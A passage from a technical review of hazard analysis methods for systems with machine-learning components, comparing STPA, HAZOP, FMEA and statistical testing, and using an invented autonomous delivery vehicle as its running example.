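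The two methods led the researchers to revise all 19 of their original requirements and add 8. Of the resulting 27, they credit 7 to STPA alone, 13 to SHARD alone and 7 to both. One revised requirement keeps the X-ray disabled until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still and the patient is ready, so a radiographer who presses the button too early will do no harm.

Analysts need to repeat the process after changing a design. For example, another revision requires the arms to loosen automatically when the robot detects that the patient is uncomfortable. This might be dangerous for someone who relies on the arms to stay upright, and the SHARD analysis rates an unintended release as a high hazard. Analysts therefore need to ask the same four questions about the new command as they asked about the old ones.

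Stefanakos and colleagues judged severity without estimating probabilities, and rated 19 of the 35 unsafe actions "high", which gives the designers little help in deciding which to deal with first. The robot is still a prototype, and the analysis relies on a description of the procedure, not on observations of patients using it. The researchers treat their requirements as a starting point for testing. They applied STPA only to human actions, so the study provides little evidence of how well STPA works on learned components.

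### Using a language model as an assistant

STPA takes time and expertise that many software teams do not have. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, propose letting a language model do much of the listing while developers make the important decisions. They tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o on a chatbot that recommends walking trails.

With the model's help, the researchers identified 20 groups of people or organisations with a stake in the chatbot, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. Reading them at one a minute would take more than 19 hours, so the researchers also used the model to merge them into 50, and a person checked how broad each merged hazard was. Merging saves a lot of work, but a rare and serious hazard could be lost when it is merged into a vague one.

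Hong and colleagues explored remedies for three of the 50 hazards: poor personalisation, no central dashboard for monitoring the system, and no way for users to withdraw consent. The missing dashboard is a missing remedy rather than a dangerous state. None of the three is likely to injure anyone, but another hazard on the list, recommending trails during hazardous conditions, could.

The proposal deals better with how to handle an unreliable model. Hong and colleagues assume that the chatbot's language model will sometimes fail to follow instructions or produce false information, and they look for controls outside it. A control can prevent a hazard, make it rarer, make it less likely to lead to a loss, or make the loss less severe. The delivery vehicle's builders could do these, respectively, by keeping it off crowded streets, adding a laser scanner, fitting a bell so that people have a chance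 to move, and lowering the top speed.

New controls can be unsafe too. When Hong and colleagues analysed their monitoring dashboard, they found nothing to ensure that anyone would look at it or keep responding after too many false alerts. They added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false ones, and a monthly check-in with the person responsible.

The only evidence is this worked example. Hong and colleagues did not compare the model's lists with those of experienced analysts or measure how many hazards it missed. They warn that developers may rely on the model too much, and that people without safety training may produce a superficial analysis. A long list of hazards can make such an analysis look thorough.

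### No test of completeness

STPA's structure lets reviewers check some of the analysis, such as whether the analysts asked all four questions about every command in the control structure and linked every unsafe action to a hazard. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) also proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps in them.

None of this shows that the control structure is complete or that the analysts thought of every context. The delivery vehicle's five controllers do not include the mechanic who disconnects the brakes for repairs. An analyst might still think of that danger by asking when sending the vehicle out would be harmful. If nobody does, the vehicle can leave the depot with its brakes disconnected even though the analysts filled in every box.

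## Finding hazards from the weaknesses of the learned component

Analysts can also start with one component, such as the pedestrian detector, list the ways its output could be wrong, and work out what each error would make the vehicle do. The two best-known methods of this kind are older than modern machine learning, and researchers have had to adapt both.

### Guide words for a detector

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) came out of the chemical industry in the 1970s. A team of specialists goes through a design one part at a time and combines what each part does with short guide words such as "no", "more" and "late". *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of combining a valve's flow with the guide words "too much" to describe a valve that lets too much through. The team then looks for the deviation's causes, consequences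 and possible remedies.

The detector's output is a set of marks showing where people are in each image. Four guide words suggest these problems:

| Guide word | Deviation | What the vehicle does | How somebody could get hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The detector does not mark a woman standing in the road | Keeps going at 15 kilometres an hour | It hits her |
| More | It marks a person where there is only a poster | Brakes hard | A cyclist close behind runs into it |
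| Late | It marks a man half a second after he steps out from behind a van | Travels another 2.1 metres before it responds | It hits him if he stepped out less than 6.4 metres ahead |
| Other than | It marks a child's reflection in a shop window and not the child | Carries on as if the child were off the road | It hits the child |

To fill in the last two columns, the team needs to know about the controller, the brakes and the street. Many deviations turn out to be harmless. A false mark on an empty street, for example, delays the vehicle by a few seconds.

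The same guide word can also describe different problems. "More" applied to the number of people gives the poster example. Applied to distance, it means the vehicle records a person as farther away than they are and brakes too late. If the team applies eight guide words to the number, position, timing and duration of the marks, it has 32 deviations to discuss for a single part, or 320 if it considers each in ten combinations of weather and light. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) warns of this "combinatorial explosion" and adds that the success of a study depends greatly on the people doing it.

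Those people may also have to choose their own guide words, because the standard list has none for the tasks of an automated vehicle. *SaSeVAL* (2021), a method for testing the safety and security of vehicles, used eight words, including "inverted" and "intermittent". "Intermittent" suits a camera-based detector well, because the team can use it to ask about people who repeatedly disappear from the vehicle's record for half a second.

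In 2015, Oliver Zendel and colleagues published CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of hazards for computer vision. They applied guide words to light sources, objects, cameras and other parts of the process that turns a scene into data, and produced more than 900 entries. Developers could use the list to check which difficult situations a set of test images covered. The first trials involved software that judges distance from a pair of cameras, but an entry about glare would also be useful to the delivery vehicle's builders. However, the catalogue mainly lists difficult scenes, so it would not lead them to ask who labelled the photographs.

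### One row of an FMEA

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the ways in which a part can fail and gives each one a score. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, used three scales from 1 to 5, for the severity of the effect, the probability of the failure, and the difficulty of noticing its cause during reviews and tests. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number of up to 125, which helps engineers decide what to deal with first. A row for the pedestrian detector might look like this:

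| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Mark every person in view |
| Failure mode | Loses a person for a second or more |
| Cause | Too few training photographs taken against a low sun |
| Effect | The vehicle drives towards the person without braking |
| Severity | 5 |
| Probability | 3 |
| Difficulty of noticing the cause | 4 |
| Risk priority number | 60 |

A single missed image is a poor choice of failure mode because most such misses are harmless. *The missing link* (2021), on perception in automated driving, groups errors into patterns and considers only the hazardous ones. A failure mode can also apply to a detector that hasn't broken. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) uses types of insufficiency as the failure modes.

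The severity score is easy to defend, since the vehicle could kill someone. The probability score of 3 is a guess. A score of 2 or 4 would change the risk priority number to 40 or 80, which could move the row from the middle of the list to the top.

Engineers can often test a mechanical part instead of guessing how likely it is to fail. A supplier can run a thousand identical brake valves until some break, and the result will be roughly valid for any town with similar conditions. But the detector's miss rate varies with the route and the season, so the row needs a different score for each, and the builders have to recheck the scores whenever they retrain the detector.

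A test result is also only an estimate. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) recommends against using a model's measured error rate directly as its failure probability. It proposes adding a margin, so that the true error rate is unlikely to be higher than the figure in the analysis. One simple margin for n test images is

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

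where δ is the accepted chance that the resulting limit is too low. Suppose the detector misses 10 of 1,000 people photographed against a low sun, an error rate of 1 per cent. With δ at 5 per cent, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the analysts would enter 4.9 per cent. More exact formulas give a smaller margin, but they too require the test images to be independent samples of what the vehicle will meet in use. Better detectors need larger tests because they produce fewer misses to count, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* identifies the shortage of data as a general obstacle to estimating the failure rates of reliable components.

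Even the scoring scales vary. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes scores from 1 to 10. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) calls failures "inevitable" when they occur more than 5 per cent of the time. Sulaman and colleagues scored a likelihood of 10 per cent as 4 and reserved 5 for about 50 per cent. A detector that missed 6 people in 100 would therefore get the top score in the medical scheme and a middling one in Sulaman and colleagues' car scheme.

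The medical paper finds that a model fits easily into an FMEA, and attributes every wrong prediction to a hardware failure, an unstable model or an improper input. These categories make the table easy to fill in, but "unstable model" gives developers little idea of what to fix.

Multiplying the scores is also a problem because they are rankings, not quantities. A fatal collision with scores of 5, 2 and 2 gets the same risk priority number, 20, as a harmless delay with scores of 1, 5 and 4. The builders should look at every row with a severity of 5, whatever its risk priority number.

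### A HAZOP with three levels

Guide words for the detector's output treat the detector as a closed box. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, proposed a version of HAZOP that also covers how people built the box and what is inside it. They call the method HILLS, and it has three levels:

- The system level covers the user, the hardware and the data passing between parts.
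- The lifecycle level covers the developers' work, such as collecting and labelling data, choosing training settings and installing the model.
- The inner level covers the layers of the network. Analysts examine every layer if there are no more than five, and otherwise group the layers into blocks by function.

Some of the old guide words take on new meanings. "Less", which might mean too little water in a chemical plant, means too little data at the lifecycle level. Qi and colleagues also added words such as "incomplete" and "perturbed", the latter for data that an attacker has altered.

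In HILLS, a problem at either of the lower levels is called a latent hazard, because no hardware is involved there and the problem cannot cause harm directly. A gap in the delivery vehicle's training photographs is one example. Nolte and colleagues instead use the phrase for the standing possibility that a vehicle in traffic will hit someone. By Leveson's definition, a latent hazard in HILLS is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. The separate name is still useful because analysts can record the detector's weaknesses without adding each one to the vehicle's list of hazards.

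The case study is an underwater robot that uses a camera to find a dock. YOLO, a widely used object detection network, processes the images, and the robot plans its path from the result. At the system level, the analysts used the guide word "no" to identify a case where the robot takes no action and the current pushes it off course. One possible cause was that the camera had stopped sending data, so they suggested adding an acoustic guidance system as a backup and keeping the robot farther from obstacles whenever it is uncertain. They could also list a wrong classification as a cause, but the system-level analysis did not explain why the network would produce one.

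The lower levels gave possible explanations. People might have labelled the images wrongly, the data might be incomplete, or somebody might have planted misleading images in it. A pooling layer in the network, which condenses information from the image, might discard details the robot needs. The developers might have set the learning rate too high, so that training adjusted the parameters in overly large steps, which can leave some of the network's units permanently at zero and unable to learn.

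The findings about the developers' work seem more valuable than those about the layers. Units stuck at zero make a network less accurate, which an ordinary test will usually reveal. A bad labelling rule can be much harder to notice, because the people who label the test images may follow it too. Qi and colleagues expect hazards to be easier to remedy at the higher levels, and they allow analysts who have already dealt with them there to skip the inner level.

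HILLS is weakest at connecting its levels. It suggests a possible link when two problems share a guide word, so "no localisation" might help explain "no action". But two experts may use different words for the same problem, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge. Qi and colleagues also sketch a diagram of causes and probabilities, with illustrative figures. The case study shows that the method can produce plausible explanations, but it does not measure how often any of the proposed causes affected the robot.

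### How trained models go wrong

The guide word "wrong" doesn't help a team much if it doesn't know how trained models go wrong. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) lists 31 root causes of failures in weapons that use machine learning. Combining these with at least 15 functions, such as navigation and target identification, gives at least 465 cases to assess. Six weaknesses are especially relevant to a camera-based detector, all discussed in the National Academies' 2025 report.

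A model has to extend patterns from other images where its training data have a gap. In an example from the National Academies, a system trained only on photographs of stop signs in clear conditions would have difficulty recognising them in harsh ones. Developers can fill some gaps with simulated images, particularly of events too dangerous to stage. But simulated images differ from real ones, so a detector that does well in the simulator may do worse on the street.

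Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases in the training data and the mix in use. It can cause errors even when the training data include every kind of case, because training reduces the total number of mistakes, sometimes by getting more rare cases wrong. The National Academies say this often happens when developers train a medical imaging system at a university hospital and doctors then use it on very different patients, such as military veterans or people in rural areas. Suppose 95 of every 100 training scans come from the university hospital's usual patients and 5 from people who resemble the veterans. An adjustment that corrects two of the usual patients' results but makes one of the other five wrong removes one mistake overall, so training would make that adjustment. At the veterans' hospital, it could give one patient in five a wrong result. Setting a separate accuracy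 target for each group, as the National Academies recommend for different scenarios, would reveal the problem before the system reached that hospital.

Models also learn to rely on spurious cues, which are features that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. One system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Training reinforces any feature that improves the predictions, even one unrelated to the animal. If most of the delivery vehicle's pedestrian photographs show people at crossings, the detector might rely on the painted stripes. Test photographs from the same streets would not reveal this. To find the problem, the builders would have to change the backgrounds or use software that shows which parts of an image led to the detector's answer.

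Labelling errors teach a model the wrong answer. To train an object detector, people draw a box around each object and name it. If they leave out the box around a half-hidden pedestrian, training penalises the detector for marking that person. Nagy and Miller imagine a weapon that navigates by recognising a turning point on the ground. Someone has labelled the point's elevation as 1,500 feet instead of 1,500 metres. The ground is about 3,400 feet higher than the label indicates, so the weapon may fly into it even though it recognises the place correctly.

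A model may also fail to recognise that something is new. In training, it learns only the features that distinguish the familiar categories. If a new object differs in other ways, the model can represent it almost exactly like a familiar one. For example, the delivery vehicle's detector might label a person on an electric unicycle as an ordinary pedestrian, because the rider is upright and the training photographs showed nobody moving at 25 kilometres an hour. A separate novelty detector might miss the rider for the same reason. Developers can test the novelty detector on objects deliberately left out of training, but the National Academies point out that nobody can check before release whether those objects are representative of the new ones it will encounter.

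Finally, very small changes to an image can change a model's answer. Consider a simplified detector that multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ.

It marks a person if the score s is above zero. An attacker who changes every pixel by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that lowers the score, reduces it by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

With 100,000 pixels and weights that average 0.001 in size, changing each pixel by 1 per cent of the full brightness range lowers the score by 1. A person might not notice the difference, but it could turn a confident detection into a miss. Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in much the same way.

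Researchers have fooled vision systems by putting stickers on real objects, so attackers do not need access to the camera's software. The National Academies reported in 2025 that models had not got much above 70 per cent accuracy on RobustBench, a benchmark for resistance to such attacks. This figure is for images altered to mislead the model, so it doesn't imply a 30 per cent error rate on ordinary images.

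### Starting from the part or from the system

HAZOP assumes that problems arise only when something deviates from the design intent. If the intent is wrong, there may be no deviation to find. For example, the delivery vehicle's five-metre braking rule is inadequate on wet paving. A HAZOP team would notice this only if it took the intent to be stopping in time rather than following the rule. An analysis of the whole vehicle starts from the constraint that the vehicle must stop in time.

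FMEA normally considers one cause at a time, so it can also overlook combinations of causes. Dong and colleagues therefore follow a HAZOP with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the events that could produce it. Suppose the vehicle hits someone only if the detector and a laser scanner both miss them. If the detector misses 2 per cent of people and the scanner misses 1 per cent, both miss 0.02 per cent if their misses are independent. Heavy rain could affect both at once and make the real figure much higher.

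Communication between people and machines is another likely gap. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of hazard analyses for automated ships. In the reviewed studies, analysts explicitly considered communication between a ship and its shore control centre only when they used STPA. This may reflect what those analysts chose to study as much as what the other methods can do.

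Starting from the system has the opposite weakness, because analysts may write "the detector misses a person" without investigating why. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. In 29 of them, the analysts modelled only the system in operation and not its development, and none looked inside the model.

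The review also introduces DeepSTPA, an extension that adds the developers' decisions and the layers of the network to the analysis. Applied to an emergency brake that learns by trial and error, it identified problems such as a reward that leaves out some of the brake's secondary goals. Qi and colleagues say ordinary STPA cannot find such mistakes, but that seems too strong, because analysts who include the developers in the control structure can ask about the reward or the training photographs. The only evidence for DeepSTPA's advantage is that the researchers themselves rated its results "comprehensive" and ordinary STPA's "partial". They also rated DeepSTPA as slower and harder to use.

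For the delivery vehicle, it makes sense to analyse the whole system first, so that the builders know which of the detector's errors matter and can concentrate on those instead of working through hundreds of combinations. The list of weaknesses can then supply causes that a system analyst would not have thought of. It may also reveal a new danger, such as the vehicle stopping repeatedly in front of an ambulance because the detector mistakes posters for people. The builders then need to go back to the system analysis.

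Few studies have compared the approaches on the same system. In *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, Sun and Li (2021) considered four methods for an automatic emergency brake and discussed combining them, but they judged the methods mainly by how easily engineers could use them. Stefanakos and colleagues used guide words for the mammography robot's technical problems and STPA for human actions, so their results do not show which method finds more hazards.

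Sulaman and colleagues ran a more direct test on a car's collision avoidance system, which uses radar, a camera and automatic braking. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA, and another then applied FMEA without reading the STPA results. The two analyses took about the same time. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21. In the paper's table comparing the two lists, 11 STPA hazards had no FMEA equivalent, and 8 FMEA hazards had no STPA equivalent. A diagram in the paper gives 9 instead of 11, apparently because two STPA hazards each matched two FMEA hazards.

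Only FMEA identified a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking and an attacker posing as a measuring device, while only STPA identified unnecessary automatic braking. STPA also gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors. Among the hazards that only one method found, all those caused by interactions between components came from STPA. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods deliver similar results, but using only one would have missed many hazards.

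The hazard totals are less informative than they appear, because the researchers counted individual missing or incorrect signals as hazards, and another analyst could have divided the signals differently. They also used a simple version of object detection and did not examine its training. They classified no hazard in either list as human error, and attributed this to the system's limited need for human input. But pressing the brake pedal during automatic braking switches off the collision avoidance system for that encounter, so a driver who presses too gently might hit the car in front.

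## Whether the absence of hazards can be shown

Sulaman and colleagues' two analyses each missed hazards that the other found, and a third might have found more. This is a problem for the 2022 definition of safety, which requires the absence of all dangerous failures and conditions. A single one that the analyses missed would make a claim of safety false.

Universal negatives are easy to prove when the cases are few and easy to inspect. A depot manager can show that no vehicle has a flat tyre by checking every tyre, although the result holds only until somebody drives over a nail. To show in the same way that the delivery vehicle has no hazards, its builders would need three things:

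1. a complete list of the hazards
2. evidence that they have controlled each one
3. a guarantee that conditions will not change afterwards

Hazards are easier to list if each one is defined as a state of the whole vehicle. "Too close to a person or object for its speed" covers most of the ways the vehicle could injure someone, and a careful team might need only a few more entries like it. The causes are much harder to list because they are as varied as low sun, a person in a lobster costume and a mechanic who disconnects the brakes. To show that the vehicle never gets too close to anyone, the builders must either rule out every cause or measure how often the vehicle gets too close, whatever the cause.

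### Three hundred million hours

Test driving measures how often dangerous events happen without requiring anyone to know their causes. The difficulty is the amount of driving it takes.

Suppose dangerous events happen at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of having none in n hours is exp(−λn), the same formula engineers use for reliability. A clean record therefore counts against high rates, because they would probably have produced an event. The highest rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of a clean record satisfies

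exp(−λn) = 0.05,

which gives

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a vehicle runs for 3,000 hours without an event, the 95 per cent upper bound on its event rate is one event in 1,000 hours. A vehicle with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of running that long without an event. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the bound.

Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, cites a target of no more than one death in 100 million hours. Demonstrating this takes about 300 million hours without a death, or 1,000 vehicles running day and night for 34 years. If one person dies during the test, the requirement rises to about 474 million hours, or 54 years. A fleet of 100 delivery vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would need more than 800 years even without a death.

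The builders could count more common events instead, such as the vehicle heading towards someone it has not detected. To show that this happens less than once in 10,000 hours, 30,000 hours without one would be enough, and 100 vehicles could complete them in a month. But the builders would then also need evidence for their estimate of how many of these events lead to a death.

A large fleet can gather evidence much faster. About 1.09 people died per 100 million miles of human driving in the United States in 2013, so showing that an automated car is no worse takes about 275 million miles without a death. If each of Waymo's 4,488 driverless vehicles drove 200 miles a day, they would cover that distance in about ten months. However, the formula assumes a constant rate, and Waymo repeatedly changed its software in 2026 in response to recalls. People in and around the cars would also face the risk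 while the company was still measuring it. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this as a circle, in which the uncertainty is too great to justify deployment but only deployment can resolve it.

### What prior knowledge can save

Engineers usually know something about a vehicle before it reaches the road. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show how to include that knowledge without exaggerating it. Bayesian statistics starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. Nobody has good grounds for so many probabilities, so Zhao and colleagues ask only for the confidence θ that the vehicle has reached ε, the failure rate its engineers were aiming for. They then find the set of probabilities that fits this belief and gives the most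 pessimistic answer.

If there have been no deaths and the rates are very small, the number of miles needed for 95 per cent confidence that the death rate is below p is approximately

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

In their main example, p is the human death rate and the engineers aimed for a rate 100 times lower. If the assessors are 90 per cent confident that the engineers succeeded, they need 69 million miles instead of 275 million. If they are only 10 per cent confident, they need 476 million. By the same formula, if the assessors are 90 per cent confident that the vehicle is ten times better than Dietterich's target, the 34 years fall to about nine and a half.

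Prior knowledge cannot support a claim that the vehicle is better than its engineers' goal. As p gets closer to ε, the required distance grows without limit. The formula also gives zero miles when θ is 95 per cent, so anyone that confident at the start needs no road test. The result therefore depends heavily on the evidence for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by established methods, and on the record of similar systems. The delivery vehicle's builders might get some of that confidence from a laser scanner that applies the brake through ordinary code. But 90 per cent confidence that a vehicle is 100 times safer than a human driver would be hard to justify with such evidence.

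A mathematical proof about the detector could also raise θ, but current methods can prove very little about large networks. The National Academies reported in 2025 that verification was orders of magnitude behind the best perception models, and that existing methods could not scale to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that existing methods can give provable guarantees for learned components and recommend statistical guarantees instead. Dietterich proposes a more limited check, which measures how far a model's output strays from a straight line between two neighbouring training examples. A small difference means the model behaves predictably between them. Dietterich warns that the available technique may not scale. More powerful proof software could help with the size of the networks, but someone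 would still have to define what counts as a pedestrian before the software could prove that the detector finds them all.

### When the city or the software changes

Zhao and colleagues also consider a company that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and wants to move to another. If the company is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, it needs no further test miles. If it is 99 per cent confident, it needs about 19 million more, and if it is 80 per cent confident, about 170 million. The same figures apply to a new version of the software that is probably no worse than the old one.

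The last figure is surprising, because the first city required only 69 million miles in total. The company had a direct reason to believe that the car met its goal in the first city, but for the second it has only a comparison with the first. Beyond a certain point, more clean driving in the first city increases the amount needed in the second, because an extraordinarily good record makes it more likely that the first city was unusually easy.

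A calculation in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) shows a similar limit. An assessor who has seen a vehicle complete 200 test scenarios without failure in its new surroundings is 84.4 per cent confident that it meets the required failure rate. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old surroundings raises this to only 89.9 per cent, and the gain levels off as more are added. The limit depends on what the assessor believed at the start, including how likely they thought it was that the new surroundings were no harder than the old ones.

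The records themselves may be too vague. An autonomous vehicle's safety monitor might make 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", assessors can't tell which ones could have killed someone. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Better logging solves only part of the problem. If the vehicle brakes and nobody gets hurt, an analyst can decide whether braking was necessary only by reconstructing what would have happened without it.

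### Many rare hazards

The remaining danger may have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a large share of the total comes from many events that are each very rare. Koopman and Widen argue that if road hazards follow this pattern, developers may be unable to find and deal with enough of them before release. In Leveson's terms, most of these hazards would be causes or triggering conditions.

The two vehicles in this invented example have the same overall rate of dangerous events:

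| | A few common causes | Many rare causes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of causes | 10 | 100,000 |
| How often each one occurs | Once in 1 million hours | Once in 10 billion hours |
| Overall rate of dangerous events | Once in 100,000 hours | Once in 100,000 hours |
| Events expected in 10 million test hours | 100 | 100 |
| Causes the test reveals | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Rate after engineers fix those causes | Close to zero | 99.9 per cent of the original rate |

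The engineers fix everything they find in both cases, but the second vehicle is hardly any safer. Nearly every event in its test has a different cause, and about 99,900 causes remain. After release, its owners will keep encountering dangers nobody has seen before.

The argument depends on the shape of the distribution, which nobody knows exactly for public roads. It also applies mainly to engineers who deal with causes one at a time. A lower top speed reduces the danger from many causes at once, including ones nobody has discovered. Koopman and Widen accept that technical measures may make a vehicle acceptably safe despite a heavy tail. They insist only that its builders cannot ignore the probability that substantial risk will remain after release.

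### Leaving the operating limits unnoticed

A test result applies only to the conditions in which the vehicle drove, so the vehicle has to stay within its operational design domain. Koopman and Widen argue that an autonomous vehicle has to enforce its own limits, even when conditions change during a trip, because it has no driver or pilot to do so.

Some limits are easy to monitor. The delivery vehicle can use a rain sensor to detect when the weather is no longer dry. It is much harder for the vehicle to detect a change its builders never thought of. In Koopman and Widen's examples, a model trained on too few people in yellow clothing might not recognise a construction worker directing traffic, and another might treat the yellow tape around an emergency scene as a harmless bit of plastic. In both cases, the vehicle would keep driving as if it were still within its limits.

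A little unnoticed time outside the limits can outweigh a lot of good driving inside them. Suppose the delivery vehicle causes one death in 100 million hours within its operational design domain and one in 100,000 hours outside it. If it spends 1 per cent of its time outside, the overall rate is

0.99 × 0.00000001 + 0.01 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00000011,

or about 11 deaths in 100 million hours. That is 11 times the rate its builders demonstrated, even though their figure for the permitted conditions was correct. A novelty detector would help, but Dietterich notes that no method can guarantee to detect everything new.

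### Forecasting trouble three seconds ahead

If builders cannot eliminate every dangerous situation before release, they can try to detect one as it develops. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, tested monitors that do this without access to the learned component's internals. Because a wrong output is often harmless, these monitors forecast whether the whole system is about to break a safety requirement, whereas many earlier ones look for unusual inputs or uncertain outputs.

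Their main example is an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller steers it back. The aircraft must stay within five metres, so the safety metric is

y = |distance from the centreline| − 5.

The requirement is broken when y reaches zero. The monitor uses the recent values of y, the network's recent outputs and details such as the time of day and the cloud cover to forecast a range of possible values of y for each of the next three seconds. The researchers took three seconds as the minimum time a person needs to take over. The monitor raises an alarm if a chosen value near the dangerous end of that range reaches zero.

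Sharifi and colleagues trained four kinds of forecasting model on 1,996 simulated runs. The best was a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a type of neural network designed for forecasting. They also tested the models on a second aircraft requirement, which was to point within five degrees of the centreline. The results for the best model depended on how cautious its alarm was:

| Requirement | Alarm setting | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct |
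|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 metres | Middle of the forecast range | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Within 5 metres | Most cautious | Nearly 100% | 92.4% |
| Within 5 degrees | Middle of the forecast range | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Within 5 degrees | Most cautious | 93.2% | 30.8% |

At the most cautious setting, the monitor missed about 17 of roughly 49,000 distance violations. It missed about 7 per cent of heading violations, and more than two-thirds of its heading alarms were false. In a smaller test with a simulated car that had to stay in its lane, the monitor predicted 98.5 per cent of violations at the same setting, with about two false alarms for every three correct ones.

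The distance results probably overstate how well the models predict. In many runs, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than five metres from the real one, and an aircraft already that far off course is easy to predict because it will usually still be there three seconds later. The researchers also tested each model on the later part of the same simulated runs it had learned from, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform in entirely new situations.

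Three seconds of warning would be plenty for the delivery vehicle, because it covers 12.5 metres in that time and needs only 4.3 metres to stop on dry paving. The more basic difficulty is that its safety metric would be the distance to the nearest person, which it cannot measure if its detector has missed that person. The aircraft's monitor had the true distance from the centreline. The vehicle would need a laser scanner or another independent sensor to get an equivalent measurement.

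### Safety cases after release

A safety case written before release relies on predictions about the road, which its writers can check once the vehicle is working. Koopman and Widen note that UL 4600 requires builders to do this through Safety Performance Indicators and feedback from the field. For example, the delivery vehicle's safety case might claim that the detector finds 99 of every 100 wheelchair users. If the scanner's records show that the detector finds only 97, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt. The owner can then take the vehicle off the busiest streets while the builders retrain the detector.

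Field data can also justify releasing a fleet in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues that uses safe operation so far to support a prediction about a limited period ahead. That prediction determines how far the company may expand. As a rough illustration, after 100,000 hours without a dangerous event, the 3/n bound is 3 events in 100,000 hours, so the company can expect at most 0.03 events in the next 1,000 hours. This is a much weaker claim than one death in 100 million hours, but the evidence supports it. Another 1,000 hours without a dangerous event would support a slightly larger next step.

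*Positive Trust Balance* breaks the circle by accepting some uncertainty at release. Its framework combines testing and rigorous engineering with feedback after deployment and a good safety culture. The public is still exposed to the risk while the company learns, some people more than others. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department occurred in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. A safety case should therefore state who bears the early risk as well as how large it is.

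### Safety as control and continual redesign

Dietterich takes this further and treats safety as something people must maintain. Like Leveson, Dietterich counts organisations, regulators and elected officials among a system's controllers. These controllers must keep the system safe despite disturbances such as budget cuts, staff reductions and new kinds of event on the road.

They can do this only if they notice problems early, so Dietterich recommends tracking the number of anomalies and near misses they detect. Some near misses, such as sudden hard braking, are easy to record, but others don't show up in the vehicle's own measurements. Suppose a car must stay two metres away from pedestrians, and someone jumps out of its way. The car records a gap of more than two metres and no problem. The analyst has to ask whether the car would have come too close if the person had not moved, and Dietterich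 says AI still needs methods for answering this kind of question.

Detecting a problem is only useful if somebody can change the design. Dietterich argues that engineers often make a system cheaper and lighter until it can barely cope with the hazards they know about, which leaves little margin for new ones. Dietterich therefore wants them to keep the design process "on standby", so that they can reopen earlier decisions when something unexpected happens. If the delivery vehicle's builders keep their calculations for a version with a second sensor, they can add one after a near miss much sooner than if they had to start again.

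Continual redesign is a more realistic aim than the absence of all hazards, but it does not determine when a vehicle is safe enough to release. The suggested measures are also ambiguous, because a rise in reported near misses may mean that the vehicle has become more dangerous or that its owner has become better at noticing them. Continual redesign therefore works best alongside a limit on risk.

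### Models with no fixed use

Unlike the delivery vehicle, which has a purpose and a list of streets, a general-purpose model such as the language model behind a chatbot can suggest a recipe, write control software for a pump or advise a nurse on a dose. Dietterich points out that these models have no operational design domain except in narrow applications. The hazards depend on the use, so nobody can list them in advance. A million harmless recipes would give an upper bound of about three per million on the rate of harmful recipes, but that bound would not apply to advice on doses. The mix of uses also changes as people think of new ones.

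Dobbe concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron. The argument is roughly as follows:

1. Safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who use it and its surroundings.
2. Engineers can set safety requirements only for a system with a known use, and then work out what these demand of the model.
3. A general-purpose model has no particular use.
4. Therefore nobody can establish that such a model is safe on its own.

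Output filters and training on human feedback do not change this conclusion, because they can make a model more reliable without showing what its outputs will do. For many safety-critical uses, Dobbe recommends a simpler model built for the purpose.

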